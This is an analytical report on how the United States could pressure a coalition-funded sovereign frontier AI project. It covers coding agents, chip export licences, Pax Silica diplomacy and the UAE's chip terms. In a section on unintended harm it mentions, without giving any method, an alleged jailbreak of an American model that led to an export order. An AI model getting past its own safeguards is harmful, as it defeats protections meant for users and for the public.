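# US retaliation against a foreign sovereign AI project: the available levers, their effects and a coalition's defences

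## What a sovereign frontier AI project would need in its first years

A sovereign frontier AI project is a government-backed effort, outside the United States and China, to build and control frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The states most likely to try are middle powers such as Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which have substantial economic or technical weight but no frontier developer of their own. A coalition of these states that funded, hosted and protected a project together would at first depend on the United States for much of what it needed. That dependence would give Washington several levers, which are things it supplies or controls and can withhold, tax or restrict to change another state's conduct.

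All government AI projects to date are far smaller than those of the leading American companies. On 2 December 2026 seven EU states and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, which pools public computing capacity and private investment in one laboratory (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). It is due to start in the second quarter of 2027 with over €1 billion in initial funding, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The EU is also offering €10 billion of public money for seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each (McNeil, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026). Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (2026) counted only about €1 billion of firm commitments and pointed out that the chips would still be American. Germany's innovation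 agency, SPRIND, is running a €125 million contest to produce three European labs by autumn 2028.

The wish for control starts with a fear that service will be interrupted. A European Commission report of June 2026, quoted by McNeil, warned that reliance on foreign cloud and AI services carries "risks to service continuity". In the same month, a US export-control order led Anthropic, one of the main American developers, to suspend two models for all users. That fear alone would justify only backup systems, which cost much less than a frontier developer. The case for building a frontier developer also depends on the belief that second-best models are not good enough. In the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), experts called non-frontier models an imperfect substitute for frontier ones. Most of the dispute over a sovereign project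 is about how imperfect a substitute they are.

### How a supplier's position becomes pressure

The standard account of this kind of dependence comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019), who named it "weaponized interdependence". Global networks of money, information and goods tend to grow lopsided, with a few hubs having far more connections than other nodes. A state with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it to learn about adversaries, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut an adversary off from the network, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, summarizes the idea as a bargaining advantage that an actor draws from its position in a network.

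A state needs both legal authority over a hub and domestic institutions that can make the hub's owner obey. Farrell and Newman illustrate this with two cases. The United States and its allies, so long as they agreed, could both monitor the financial messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers and cut others off from it. On the internet, the United States could make American companies hand over information, but it had no institution for requiring them to shut other states out.

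AI in 2026 looks more like the banking case. Export-control law provides the institution, because it lets the US Commerce Department require an export licence (a government permission) before a controlled item, or access to it, goes to a foreign person or country. The department's foreign direct product rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The panopticon effect gets less attention in this debate but would plausibly apply too. A project that wrote its training software with an American coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little supervision) would send much of that software to an American company's servers.

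Mutual dependence restrains both sides only if both can withstand a cutoff for about as long. A new project with no chips, no models and impatient government funders can't withstand one for long, even though American companies also depend on foreign suppliers. Brookings lists lithography systems, optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips require, among the things those companies buy from Europe, Japan and South Korea. This gives some support to an older school of thought, associated with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, which holds that dependence on a hub usually runs both ways and that new hubs arise over time.

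### Leicht's plan of June 2026

*The Moonshot* (2026), by Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the most detailed public estimate of what a serious attempt would require. It describes a coalition project that costs about $500 billion over four years, which the worked examples below use as their reference project. The figures are order-of-magnitude guesses. Leicht disclaims expertise in chips and data centres and warns that the numbers "might be off by a lot".

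Leicht's likely founding members are the EU, Canada and Australia. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts that they would reliably join, because each still has a working bilateral relationship with Washington and needs US security guarantees. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation (Reed, 2026), he included all three in the ideal coalition, along with New Zealand and perhaps Taiwan. The difference matters for the coalition's leverage because Japan and South Korea bring the memory and much of the chipmaking equipment.

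The project would be a company run by its founders and organised like an existing frontier lab, with treasuries as its main investors. Leicht compares the ownership to Airbus, in that the public carries the early risk and owns the result. Each member would appoint a "czar" of ministerial or similar rank to act as an intermediary between the company and the government at home. Members would pay in their money at the start and couldn't withdraw it, so a government that left would forfeit its share. The company would also buy roughly half of the coalition's existing AI sector, firms such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, for about $25 billion, and keep the people and the data but not the brands.

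Most of the budget goes on compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Leicht estimates that the project would need 3 million chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts including supporting equipment. He puts the cost at $275–300 billion including the buildings, or somewhat under $100,000 per installed chip. All seven EU gigafactories at their minimum size would hold 700,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number needed. He adds $10 billion for grids and power stations and $3 billion for electricity. The electricity figure looks low, because running 5.5 gigawatts around the clock at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour costs about $2.9 billion a year. The $3 billion would therefore cover only one year at full load, though it could be enough if most of the clusters come online late.

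Another $25 billion would pay for computing until the project has its own clusters. The project would spend part of it renting chips on the open market and part taking over state supercomputers from the researchers who now use them. Canada's entry into the EU's supercomputer network (TechSpot, *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance*, 2026) would make it easier to pool those machines, though it doesn't add many chips. For scale, Leicht notes that Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent one large cluster. At that rate, the whole $25 billion would cover 20 months of rent.

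Staff cost about $65 billion:

- some seven founders, at $2.5 billion between them;
- around 150 senior researchers, at $10 billion;
- a technical corps of about 3,000, at $40 billion;
- at least $10 billion to compensate recruits for the shares they forfeit by leaving American labs.

Leicht's pay estimate is also loosely calculated. He gives senior pay as $5–8 million a year, which comes to $3–5 billion for 150 people over four years, half his figure or less. His case for high pay is stronger, because researchers who leave a frontier lab know its methods, and a project starting from nothing has no faster legal way to learn them than hiring those researchers. Leicht expects such hires to bring less knowledge as labs restrict what each researcher knows.

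The budget for foreign coding agents is $3 billion over the first 18 months, well under one per cent of the total. But Leicht thinks that agents already do much of the daily work in a frontier lab, and that researchers without them would be far slower. A larger budget would not guarantee access, since either the American companies or their government could refuse to sell at any price.

The last large item is $80 billion to win political support through subsidised electricity for industry, payments to regions that host data centres, and dividends for people the project harms. Leicht calls it "effectively a package of bribes". With this item included, the budget adds up to between $486 billion and $511 billion, which roughly matches the headline figure, though the individual items are open to dispute.

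Leicht does not expect any of this to happen. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), published earlier in the year, argued that middle powers should compete at using frontier AI in their governments and economies. He still prefers a division of labour in which the United States builds the models and its allies supply machines, sites and industrial know-how. He writes that readers can take *The Moonshot* as a plan or as a reductio ad absurdum, and he told Reed that no treasury in the world would happily buy its share.

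### The early phase

The project is most exposed from its launch until it runs its own large clusters and coding agents, a period of roughly two years on Leicht's schedule. He gives only a few dates, so the months below are partly inference.

- Month 0, launch. Members pay in, the founders start hiring, and the project orders chips and signs contracts for coding agents.
- Months 0 to 18 or so, rented compute. Researchers work on hired chips and state supercomputers, with foreign agents writing much of the code.
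- Months 12 to 24, first clusters. Leicht's benchmark for a big data centre is 18 to 24 months, though he thinks a good host could offer a gigawatt in one to two years.
- A few months later, first own model. He expects something rudimentary, some months behind the frontier.
- Around month 24, own agents. The project turns its model into coding agents, uses them internally and needs fewer foreign ones. If all goes well, it also has a frontier model to deploy.

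This timetable is tight. If the first big cluster takes 24 months to build, the project can have a frontier model by month 24 only if it trains the model on rented machines. The budget for foreign AI agents runs out at month 18, which suggests that Leicht expects home-grown ones by about then, and so clusters within a year or so of launch. He points to Germany, which built terminals for liquefied gas within ten months after the 2022 supply shock. The EU's gigafactories are moving more slowly. According to Brookings, the EU announced the money in February 2025, opened the tender in July 2026 and expects the first sites to run in about mid-2028. At that pace, the early phase would last more than three years, which would also lengthen the period when American pressure is most effective.

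The table gives the main inputs. The suppliers and jurisdictions describe the market as it stands; the months follow from the timeline above.

| Input | Main suppliers | Government with jurisdiction | Needed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Member treasuries | Coalition members | Month 0 |
| Coding agents | Anthropic, OpenAI | United States | Month 0 |
| Experienced researchers | Current staff of American labs | United States over its nationals and residents; members over visas | Month 0 |
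| Rented compute | Cloud companies, the largest of them American; state supercomputers | United States over its companies; members over state machines | Month 0 |
| AI chips | Nvidia, which has them made by TSMC in Taiwan | United States; Taiwan over the factories | Orders at month 0, deliveries from about month 9 |
| Sites and power | Builders and utilities in host countries | Host members | Permits at month 0, power from about month 12 |
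| Trade and security cooperation | US government | United States | From the first announcement |

An American refusal would take effect at different speeds for different inputs. A company can switch off coding agents and rented chips within a day, which would slow work immediately. A halt to chip sales would not affect chips already installed, so its effect depends on how many have arrived. Leicht hopes the project can get its chips running before the US acts. He told Reed that American officials may not take the project seriously at first, and that the chips could be running by the time they do. The coalition's proposed counter-threat, to withhold the machines and memory that American chipmaking needs, would then only have to deter a halt in sales during the months when the project is buying and installing chips.

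A sovereign frontier AI project could run short of chips even if Washington didn't block any sales. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's *Three theses on AI value capture* describes TSMC's most advanced production lines as the binding constraint on the whole industry, with Nvidia and the big cloud companies holding multi-year contracts that a newcomer can't match in reasonable time. If a coalition's chips arrived late, it might find it hard to tell whether the cause was a backlog of orders or an undeclared embargo.

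### Objections to the plan

A sovereign frontier project would first need money, and the cost deters most European strategists. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial but concentrates on access to foreign models, because a successful European project would be so expensive. Brookings recommends a "modest" joint effort centred on robotics and industrial AI, and notes that five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026 alone. Leicht's proposed project would spend an average of $125 billion a year. He argues that it needs less computing power than an American lab because it has no mass market to serve at first, that Germany alone has taken on special debt packages of comparable size, and that the treasuries would own a valuable company if the project succeeded.

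The sum seems affordable for a bloc that size. The more modest alternative would also be expensive, since Brookings puts its own industrial programme at "several hundred billion dollars over several years". The more troubling objection is that money may not be enough. Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that Meta and xAI struggle to keep up with the frontier despite almost unlimited resources. Delay would also raise the cost. Leicht told Reed in June 2026 that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion, as chips grow scarcer and American labs pull ahead. He estimates that the cost in December would be nearer $600 billion.

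Another option is a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier at a fraction of the cost. Garicano and Saa-Requejo want a coalition to fund one. It would keep a model "one or two tiers behind the frontier" and make it open-weight, so that anyone could download its trained parameters and run it on their own hardware. They argue that in most work the obstacle is organisational. A tax office that uses AI to flag fraud must still justify each decision in law, and a slightly more capable model barely helps with that. The shared model would keep prices down and provide a fallback if access to the best systems were rationed or used as a weapon.

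Leicht replies that if American models stay on open sale, a middle power should buy them and save its money. If Washington restricts access, the follower fails when it is most needed, because it can no longer study frontier models or distil them (train its own model on their outputs), and because being months behind then does real harm. He also distinguishes two kinds of "fast follower" that people confuse. One develops everything independently but more slowly, which costs almost as much as working at the frontier and never earns a lead. The other copies what it can see, so it depends on access to frontier models. A follower might not reassure Washington either, since a free model four months behind would undercut American companies' sales and make each dangerous capability available to everyone on a known schedule.

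The dilemma leaves out intermediate cases, in which access stops for a few weeks, or stays open for shops and offices but closes for defence ministries. The order against Anthropic's models was temporary, and a model some months old would keep many services running through an interruption like that. Leicht partly concedes this. He grants that followers weaken American leverage a little and are useful wherever the frontier doesn't matter, and in the interview he allowed that a lead of a few months may count for little while a new product takes two years to reach the market. The two sides differ mainly about how soon small leads start to compound, and nobody has good evidence on that. A follower of the independent kind would still leave a coalition exposed to retaliation, because it would need nearly the same American chips and coding agents as the reference project, and Washington could withhold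 them just as easily.

Guy W-J, in *The Future's Not Set*, accepts most of Leicht's premises but objects to where they lead. If anything short of $500 billion is self-deception and $500 billion is out of reach, readers will do nothing. He proposes that the same countries first pool the things the American AI industry needs from them and use these to bargain for guaranteed access to its models. The United States might well break up such a coalition by picking off its members one by one, but the $500 billion project could fail in the same way, and the coalition costs almost nothing to try. If the coalition held together and access still proved unreliable, its members could use the same structure to build a model of their own.

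Trying for access first and building only if that fails is a sensible sequence, and it is closer to Leicht's view than the exchange suggests, since he also wants to try for access first. He would prefer to host data centres for American labs in return for a contractual promise of equal access, so that the labs lobby Washington on the host's behalf. But pursuing access first can make the fallback harder. Each half-year spent bargaining makes it more expensive, and a coalition that has already used its supply-chain threats to win access to models may have little left to threaten with when it needs chips. Leicht would give up on access if America limited chip exports even to data centres in allied countries. At that point the project would not yet have ordered its chips, its largest single purchase, and could no longer be sure of getting them.

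## Pax Silica and the dispute over whether Washington would retaliate

No government has yet ordered chips for a project on this scale, so nobody knows whether Washington would refuse to sell them. The best evidence is how the United States already deals with its allies on AI. It does this mainly through Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). By then, most of the countries Leicht wants in his coalition had joined Pax Silica.

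### What signatories accept

Signatories accept almost no legal obligations under the *Pax Silica Declaration*. They affirm a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and recognise that this security depends on reliable supply chains. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the text as a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policy and works mainly as a signal.

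When Pax Silica began, Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica* described the exchange behind it, in which allies may import and take part in American software and AI infrastructure, and the United States gets access to their chipmaking, minerals and advanced production. Washington also wants to move members towards joint projects and export controls, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026). In June 2026, 35 governments signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

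Members can join shared investment projects. At a summit that June, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed the initiative, also announced $50 million for an app to speed the movement of AI goods and a training school run with Stanford University, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The benefits did not include what the EU most wanted, a guaranteed supply of chips or access to models.

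### How the EU joined, and what it failed to get

On 27 March 2026 EU member states failed to agree on opening talks about joining Pax Silica. France took most of the blame, but replied that seven other states also wanted clarification and objected to the American refusal to negotiate, according to Agence Europe's *'Pax Silica' and semi-conductors* (2026). France relented after receiving informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American chip export controls, for example on ASML's machines, according to Reiners (2026) in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, published by the Washington think tank the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). ASML is the Dutch firm whose lithography equipment prints the most advanced chips. The EU also attached a reservation, joining "without prejudice" to its rules on export controls and foreign investment, according to Agence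 Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US*.

The European Commission signed on 25 June. Roberto Viola, its most senior digital official, went to Washington for the signing, and his first request was a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and models. Reiners writes that he did not get even an informal assurance. That month Washington had barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. G7 leaders had discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", but Reiners found in October that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since.

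Of the two requests, a guarantee of supply would have required more of Washington, because it would have meant giving up a lever. The assurance on export controls only spared Europe from having to restrict its own sales, and it may not last, because a promise from the administration doesn't bind Congress. On 30 November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, was defending Europe's export controls against a US bill that could hit ASML, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026).

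Signing did not protect members in other disputes either. SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026) points out that Germany joined just after Washington had announced an investigation into German drug prices. The investigation came under Section 301, a US trade law that allows tariffs in response to practices Washington considers unfair.

In November the United States tried to widen Pax Silica into an economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate. Nine partners signed the new text with the United States in San Francisco, well under half the number that backed the original declaration. The text sets up five working groups to protect strategic technology and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according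 to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Allies could evidently resist American wording, at least while the stakes were low.

### The draft letter of August 2026

The strongest hint that Washington might object to an allied project comes from a draft State Department letter that it may never have sent. In August Reuters described the draft, which was addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, including some that had not joined Pax Silica. Officials wrote that signing the Pax Silica Declaration was a commitment, and that no country could combine it with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Countries that did so would face exclusion from the American coalition.

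The probable target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Chinese President Xi Jinping had launched in July. Kazakhstan, a potential source of critical minerals, was the only country known to have joined both that organization and Pax Silica. An anonymous US official told Reuters that "you can't have it both ways", plainly referring to China.

The draft doesn't name China, and Brookings argues that the draft's wording is broad enough to cover joint efforts unrelated to China. It says middle powers must now ask whether Pax Silica allows them to build any independent capacity together. Only this broad reading matters much for the EU. As late as 23 October, the EU had received no formal invitation to the Chinese organisation, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica as It Plans Up to Seven AI* (2026), so a ban on dual membership alone would not have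 required it to change anything.

But this reading relies heavily on one adjective in an undated draft, and Reuters could not establish when the department meant to send it or whether officials would change it first. The department would not comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". The wording also covers only initiatives that both duplicate the American one and have expectations that conflict with it. A jointly owned AI company would duplicate what American labs do, but its owners could still meet their Pax Silica commitments. The conflict would arise if they also agreed to withhold memory or chipmaking machines from the United States, which is the counter-threat that Leicht's plan relies on.

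### Helberg's case against digital sovereignty

Helberg sets out his objection in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, which mainly attacks proposals at the United Nations for every country to own a minimum of computers, data and models, an aim he calls "backward and counterproductive". He starts from a Silicon Valley argument that a company copying an existing product enters a crowded market and loses its profits, while one that invents something new has no competitors and keeps what it earns. Applying this to states, he describes forty governments each funding a national champion in a market too small to support one. He calls the result "synchronized mediocrity", with each champion rebuilding last year's breakthrough while American firms work on the next.

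Helberg instead proposes "innovation sovereignty", the ability to create what doesn't yet exist. He argues that a country should own its "learning loop", the knowledge its companies and institutions build up as they use the technology, rather than hoard a model that will be obsolete within a year. His example is 5G. The United States had no national champion to make the radios and base stations, so American companies bought them from trusted allies and built the cloud services and software that run over the network. He presents Pax Silica as the same idea on a larger scale, with one partner supplying compute, another minerals and others talent or capital.

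Much of this does not apply to the reference project, which would pool money precisely to avoid forty small champions. The warning about rebuilding last year's breakthrough is harder to dismiss, because Leicht himself expects the project's first model to be some months behind the frontier. But in the 5G example, buying from allies worked for the United States because it could count on them to keep selling, and Europeans doubt that they can count on the United States to do the same. Reiners complains that Helberg never addresses why Europe wants sovereignty, and the main reason is fear of a cutoff.

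The essay contains no threat against governments that go ahead anyway. Helberg predicts that they will waste their money.

### Reasons to expect retaliation

Brookings thinks even the modest industrial effort it recommends "would likely invite a U.S. reaction". Washington could threaten to attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten the end-use terms in cloud contracts, or use security ties to discourage countries from taking part. It could also invoke Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national-security grounds, against semiconductors and chipmaking equipment. Brookings gives no probabilities, and it describes threats, which governments often don't carry out. But if a programme for robots and factories would provoke this reaction, a direct rival to American labs should provoke a stronger one.

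The forecast depends first on Washington disliking the aim, and the evidence for that is good. In February 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly signed a cable telling American diplomats to combat other countries' data-sovereignty measures as threats to AI services and cloud computing (Görgen, 2026, *How Trump's Data Regulation Crackdown Undermines Digital Sovereignty*). Rules on where data may be stored are a much milder form of independence than a rival frontier developer.

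Washington also favours approved consortia that sell American AI abroad. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) explains that they can get government financing and preferential export licences. A project that bought its chips outside the programme might wait longer for them than a customer inside it, even if no official had decided to punish the project.

Washington would have a second motive to retaliate if the foreign project succeeded. In an interview with Seth (2026), *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, Helberg defended the June order against Anthropic's models as protecting American and allied infrastructure from cyberattacks. He had earlier spoken of a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*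 (2026). By the same reasoning, an equally capable model in foreign hands should worry Washington more, because American officials could not delay its release and would have to trust someone else to keep its parameters from being stolen or published. This is an inference, and Helberg made neither remark about an allied project.

This fear of proliferation would probably come late. American levers are strongest in the early phase, when the project has no dangerous model, and by the time it has one, it should also have its own clusters. Officials would therefore lose much of their leverage by waiting for proof that the project works, but acting early would strain diplomatic relations to stop something that might have failed anyway. Leicht is betting that they will wait, which looks risky. Within months, American companies would notice an order for millions of chips and the loss of senior researchers,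 and they could press Washington to act.

### Whether the costs would hold Washington back

Reiners thinks European fears of a "kill switch" are overblown. He argues that the White House could coerce its allies in ways that would hurt the US less than ordering the country's most profitable companies to stop serving them. He adds that officials know restrictions can drive buyers to other suppliers, and notes that they relaxed controls on Nvidia's sales to China in 2025 for that reason.

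This is a good argument against cutting off a continent, but it is weaker for a sovereign project, which is a single customer. Leicht's budget for foreign coding agents, $3 billion over 18 months, comes to about $167 million a month spread over several suppliers. The chip order would be far larger, but while chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell most of them to other buyers. The greater harm to the United States would be indirect, if other customers concluded that they might be next. Reiners also concedes that some forms of coercion would do less harm to the United States, so his argument suggests that a shutdown of services is less likely but doesn't rule out tariffs or slow licences.

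The United States also needs allies against China. Reiners points to Europe's part in breaking China's hold on critical minerals. In the RAND report *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, Giambertoni (2026) looked at four ways AI might develop and concluded that working with Europe on lithography and common testing standards would probably benefit the United States in all of them. She calls European wariness of dependence "neither irrational nor hostile", in effect advising the United States not to punish it.

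American interests don't reliably predict American behaviour, though. Washington opened the case over German drug prices while it was recruiting Germany. It also let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China for a fee while asking partners to coordinate their export controls. In CEPA's *Pax Silica: Can It Stop China?*, Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security described this as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington". The need for allies probably limits how harsh the pressure gets and makes quieter methods, such as separate offers to individual members, more attractive.

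Washington might also leave the project alone because it expects it to fail. Helberg's essay is consistent with that possibility. The Rubio cable fits it less well, since governments don't usually instruct their diplomats to oppose projects they consider harmless.

The evidence suggests that an open, punitive cutoff at launch is unlikely. Washington seems much more likely to put conditions on chip licences or threaten tariffs as part of another dispute. The new European Future AI Initiative will do little to settle whether Washington would retaliate, because it is too small to give Washington much reason to react.

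### Harm without a demand

The United States can also do similar damage without intending to coerce anyone. Reiners reads the June order as the administration's "kneejerk response" to an alleged jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) when export controls were the only tool it had available. Helberg's explanation also suggests that the motive was security, not a quarrel with allies, but foreign users still lost access to the models for three weeks.

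Verdi, of the European Council on Foreign Relations, warns that besides direct coercion, Europe could face shutdowns or limits on how much American technology it may import, for any number of reasons. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* describes a hypothetical deliberate case, in which Washington asks cloud companies to cut off Denmark during a confrontation over Greenland.

Coercion and emergency security orders call for different defences. Coercion comes with a demand, so a coalition can concede, bargain or threaten something in return. An emergency security order has no demand to negotiate over, and the officials who issue it may not have considered allies at all. A counter-threat would not deter such an order, but having spare chips and a second model ready would help.

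The reasons for expecting American restraint are also weaker here. The June order cut off American users too, so concern for paying customers did not prevent it. Officials' belief that a sovereign project was hopeless would not protect it either, because an order of this kind would affect a coalition that had done nothing to provoke it. One episode is not enough to estimate how often such orders will occur, but a project that must rely on American services for two years should plan for at least one interruption.

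Consultation might reduce this risk. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026) that trusted partners should help design controls, so that all apply similar standards and none has them imposed on it. In July the EU was discussing a regular dialogue with Washington covering frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. This could give European governments some warning of the next emergency order, but it would do little to protect them from deliberate pressure.

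## Nvidia chips: export licences and the terms given to the United Arab Emirates

As of December 2026, a company in Germany, Canada or Japan can buy Nvidia's best AI chips without a US export licence, so long as it has no Chinese parent and doesn't rent much of the capacity to Chinese firms. American officials currently choose to allow this. Leicht thinks they could block sales to a sovereign project very easily, because they already have the legal powers and one American company supplies the chips.

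### How Washington can stop a shipment

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Act exempts BIS from the advance notice, public comment and delay usually required before a US agency's rule takes effect, as BIS notes in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Exporters had to comply with chip controls that BIS filed on 16 November 2026 three days later.

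BIS needs jurisdiction over chips before it can stop a shipment. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, and many of them reach customers without ever entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule still applies American export law to goods made abroad if the maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Leading chip factories all depend on American machines and design software. In January 2025, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* extended the version for advanced AI chips to goods "destined to any location worldwide". BIS can therefore require a licence for chips shipped from Taiwan to Munich.

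BIS must then impose a licence requirement, which can apply to a country, a use or a company. In November it added five countries to the list of destinations that require licences and restricted chips for any data centre that sells substantial computing power to Chinese firms. The quickest method is an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without a published rule. Nvidia learned in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, though Washington later reversed the decision, as Brookings notes. A similar notice covering sales to the sovereign project could halt deliveries within a day.

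After that, officials decide on each application. They can refuse it, approve it with conditions or leave it unanswered. The last may be the most awkward for a coalition, because Washington would not have announced a hostile act that the coalition could respond to. Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre and estimated that opening a year late would cost it more than $500 million over its life. In proportion, a one-gigawatt cluster would lose over $5 billion. The model describes a commercial site with paying customers, so the figure is only a rough guide for a research project, but a year's delay would also hurt a developer trying to keep up with the most advanced AI.

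Shipments already on their way might still arrive. The November rule gives some of them a 30-day grace period, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster. On the project's schedule, that would save at most about a month of deliveries.

BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A European project can therefore rent American machines without a licence. BIS has now restricted such rentals to Chinese customers by controlling the chips that go into the data centres serving them. It could do the same to data centres that serve the project, and their owners would then have to choose between keeping the project as a customer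 and securing their own future supply of chips.

### From the diffusion rule to the controls of November 2026

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to require export licences for AI chips worldwide through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which also restricted the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. According to Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, the framework sorted countries into three tiers: allies that could buy unlimited chips, a large middle group that faced limits, and countries of concern that could buy none. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, so a project with sites across Europe would have faced two sets of rules.

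The Trump administration dropped the scheme before it had much effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. The press release did not repeal the rule, so the worldwide licence requirement remained in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS enforced it only for certain destinations and for companies headquartered in, or with parent companies in, places such as China. During that time, allies' chip shipments moved freely because officials chose not to apply a rule that covered them.

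In early 2026 the department drafted a replacement that would have treated allies much more harshly. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that virtually all exports would have needed American permission. Alper and Nellis, reporting for Reuters, described conditions that grew with the size of the order:

- Below 1,000 chips, a buyer could avoid a licence if the seller monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that stopped them from being linked into a cluster.
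- For up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give assurances to Washington.
- For up to 200,000 chips, American export-control officials might also visit the site.
- From 200,000 chips, Washington might demand security guarantees or investment in American AI data centres.

The reference project needs 3 million chips over 48 months. If they arrive evenly, that is 62,500 a month, and the project would pass 200,000 in the fourth month. Even one EU gigafactory, with at least 100,000 chips, would have needed government assurances under the draft. Saif Khan, a security official under Biden, told Alper and Nellis that the draft's breadth raised concerns that the administration wanted to use it "as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security".

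The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after sending it to other agencies. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration. On 16 March the department opened its programme for approved exporters of American AI. Fudan University analysts argue that the draft and the programme were parallel policies, neither replacing the other. That seems right, since both would let Washington choose which foreign buyers get good terms. The draft and its withdrawal suggest that officials disagreed about whether to demand something in return from allies that placed large orders.

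The November rule settled the legal position for now. It formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule and again required licences for three groups of countries that Washington lists over national security, missile technology or arms embargoes. It also required them for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS feared that buyers there would divert chips to China. Leicht's proposed members are on neither list. But Morrison Foerster point out that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, so it already has jurisdiction over their chips and could require licences just by adding these countries to a list.

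Singapore's treatment should worry the coalition because its companies needed export licences eleven months after it became one of the first countries to sign the Pax Silica Declaration. American-headquartered companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Washington could use the same exemption in Europe to keep American cloud companies supplied while it delayed a European competitor's licences.

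The new control on data centres would be easier for the project to comply with. It applies when a site, or several sites linked to work as one, provides Chinese firms with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to roughly 330 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at their published speed. A gigafactory would reach it by leasing a third of one per cent of its capacity to a Chinese company. The project could refuse Chinese customers, but it would also have to check that the cloud companies it rented from had refused them.

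### What the United Arab Emirates accepted

The UAE's experience shows what the US government asks of a friendly government that wants chips in bulk. In May 2025 the two countries agreed on a framework for cooperation on AI and semiconductors. Press reports said the plan was for up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, two-thirds of what the reference project would buy. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, waited until November 2025 for approval to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest processors, about 17 days' worth of the reference project's deliveries. Licence-free access came in July 2026, 14 months after the framework.

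By then the UAE had agreed to invest in the United States as part of the chip arrangement. In the Federal Register, BIS also mentions more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment there and the UAE's help in the war against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presented the new access as a reward for that help. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also noted the revenue the access would bring American technology companies.

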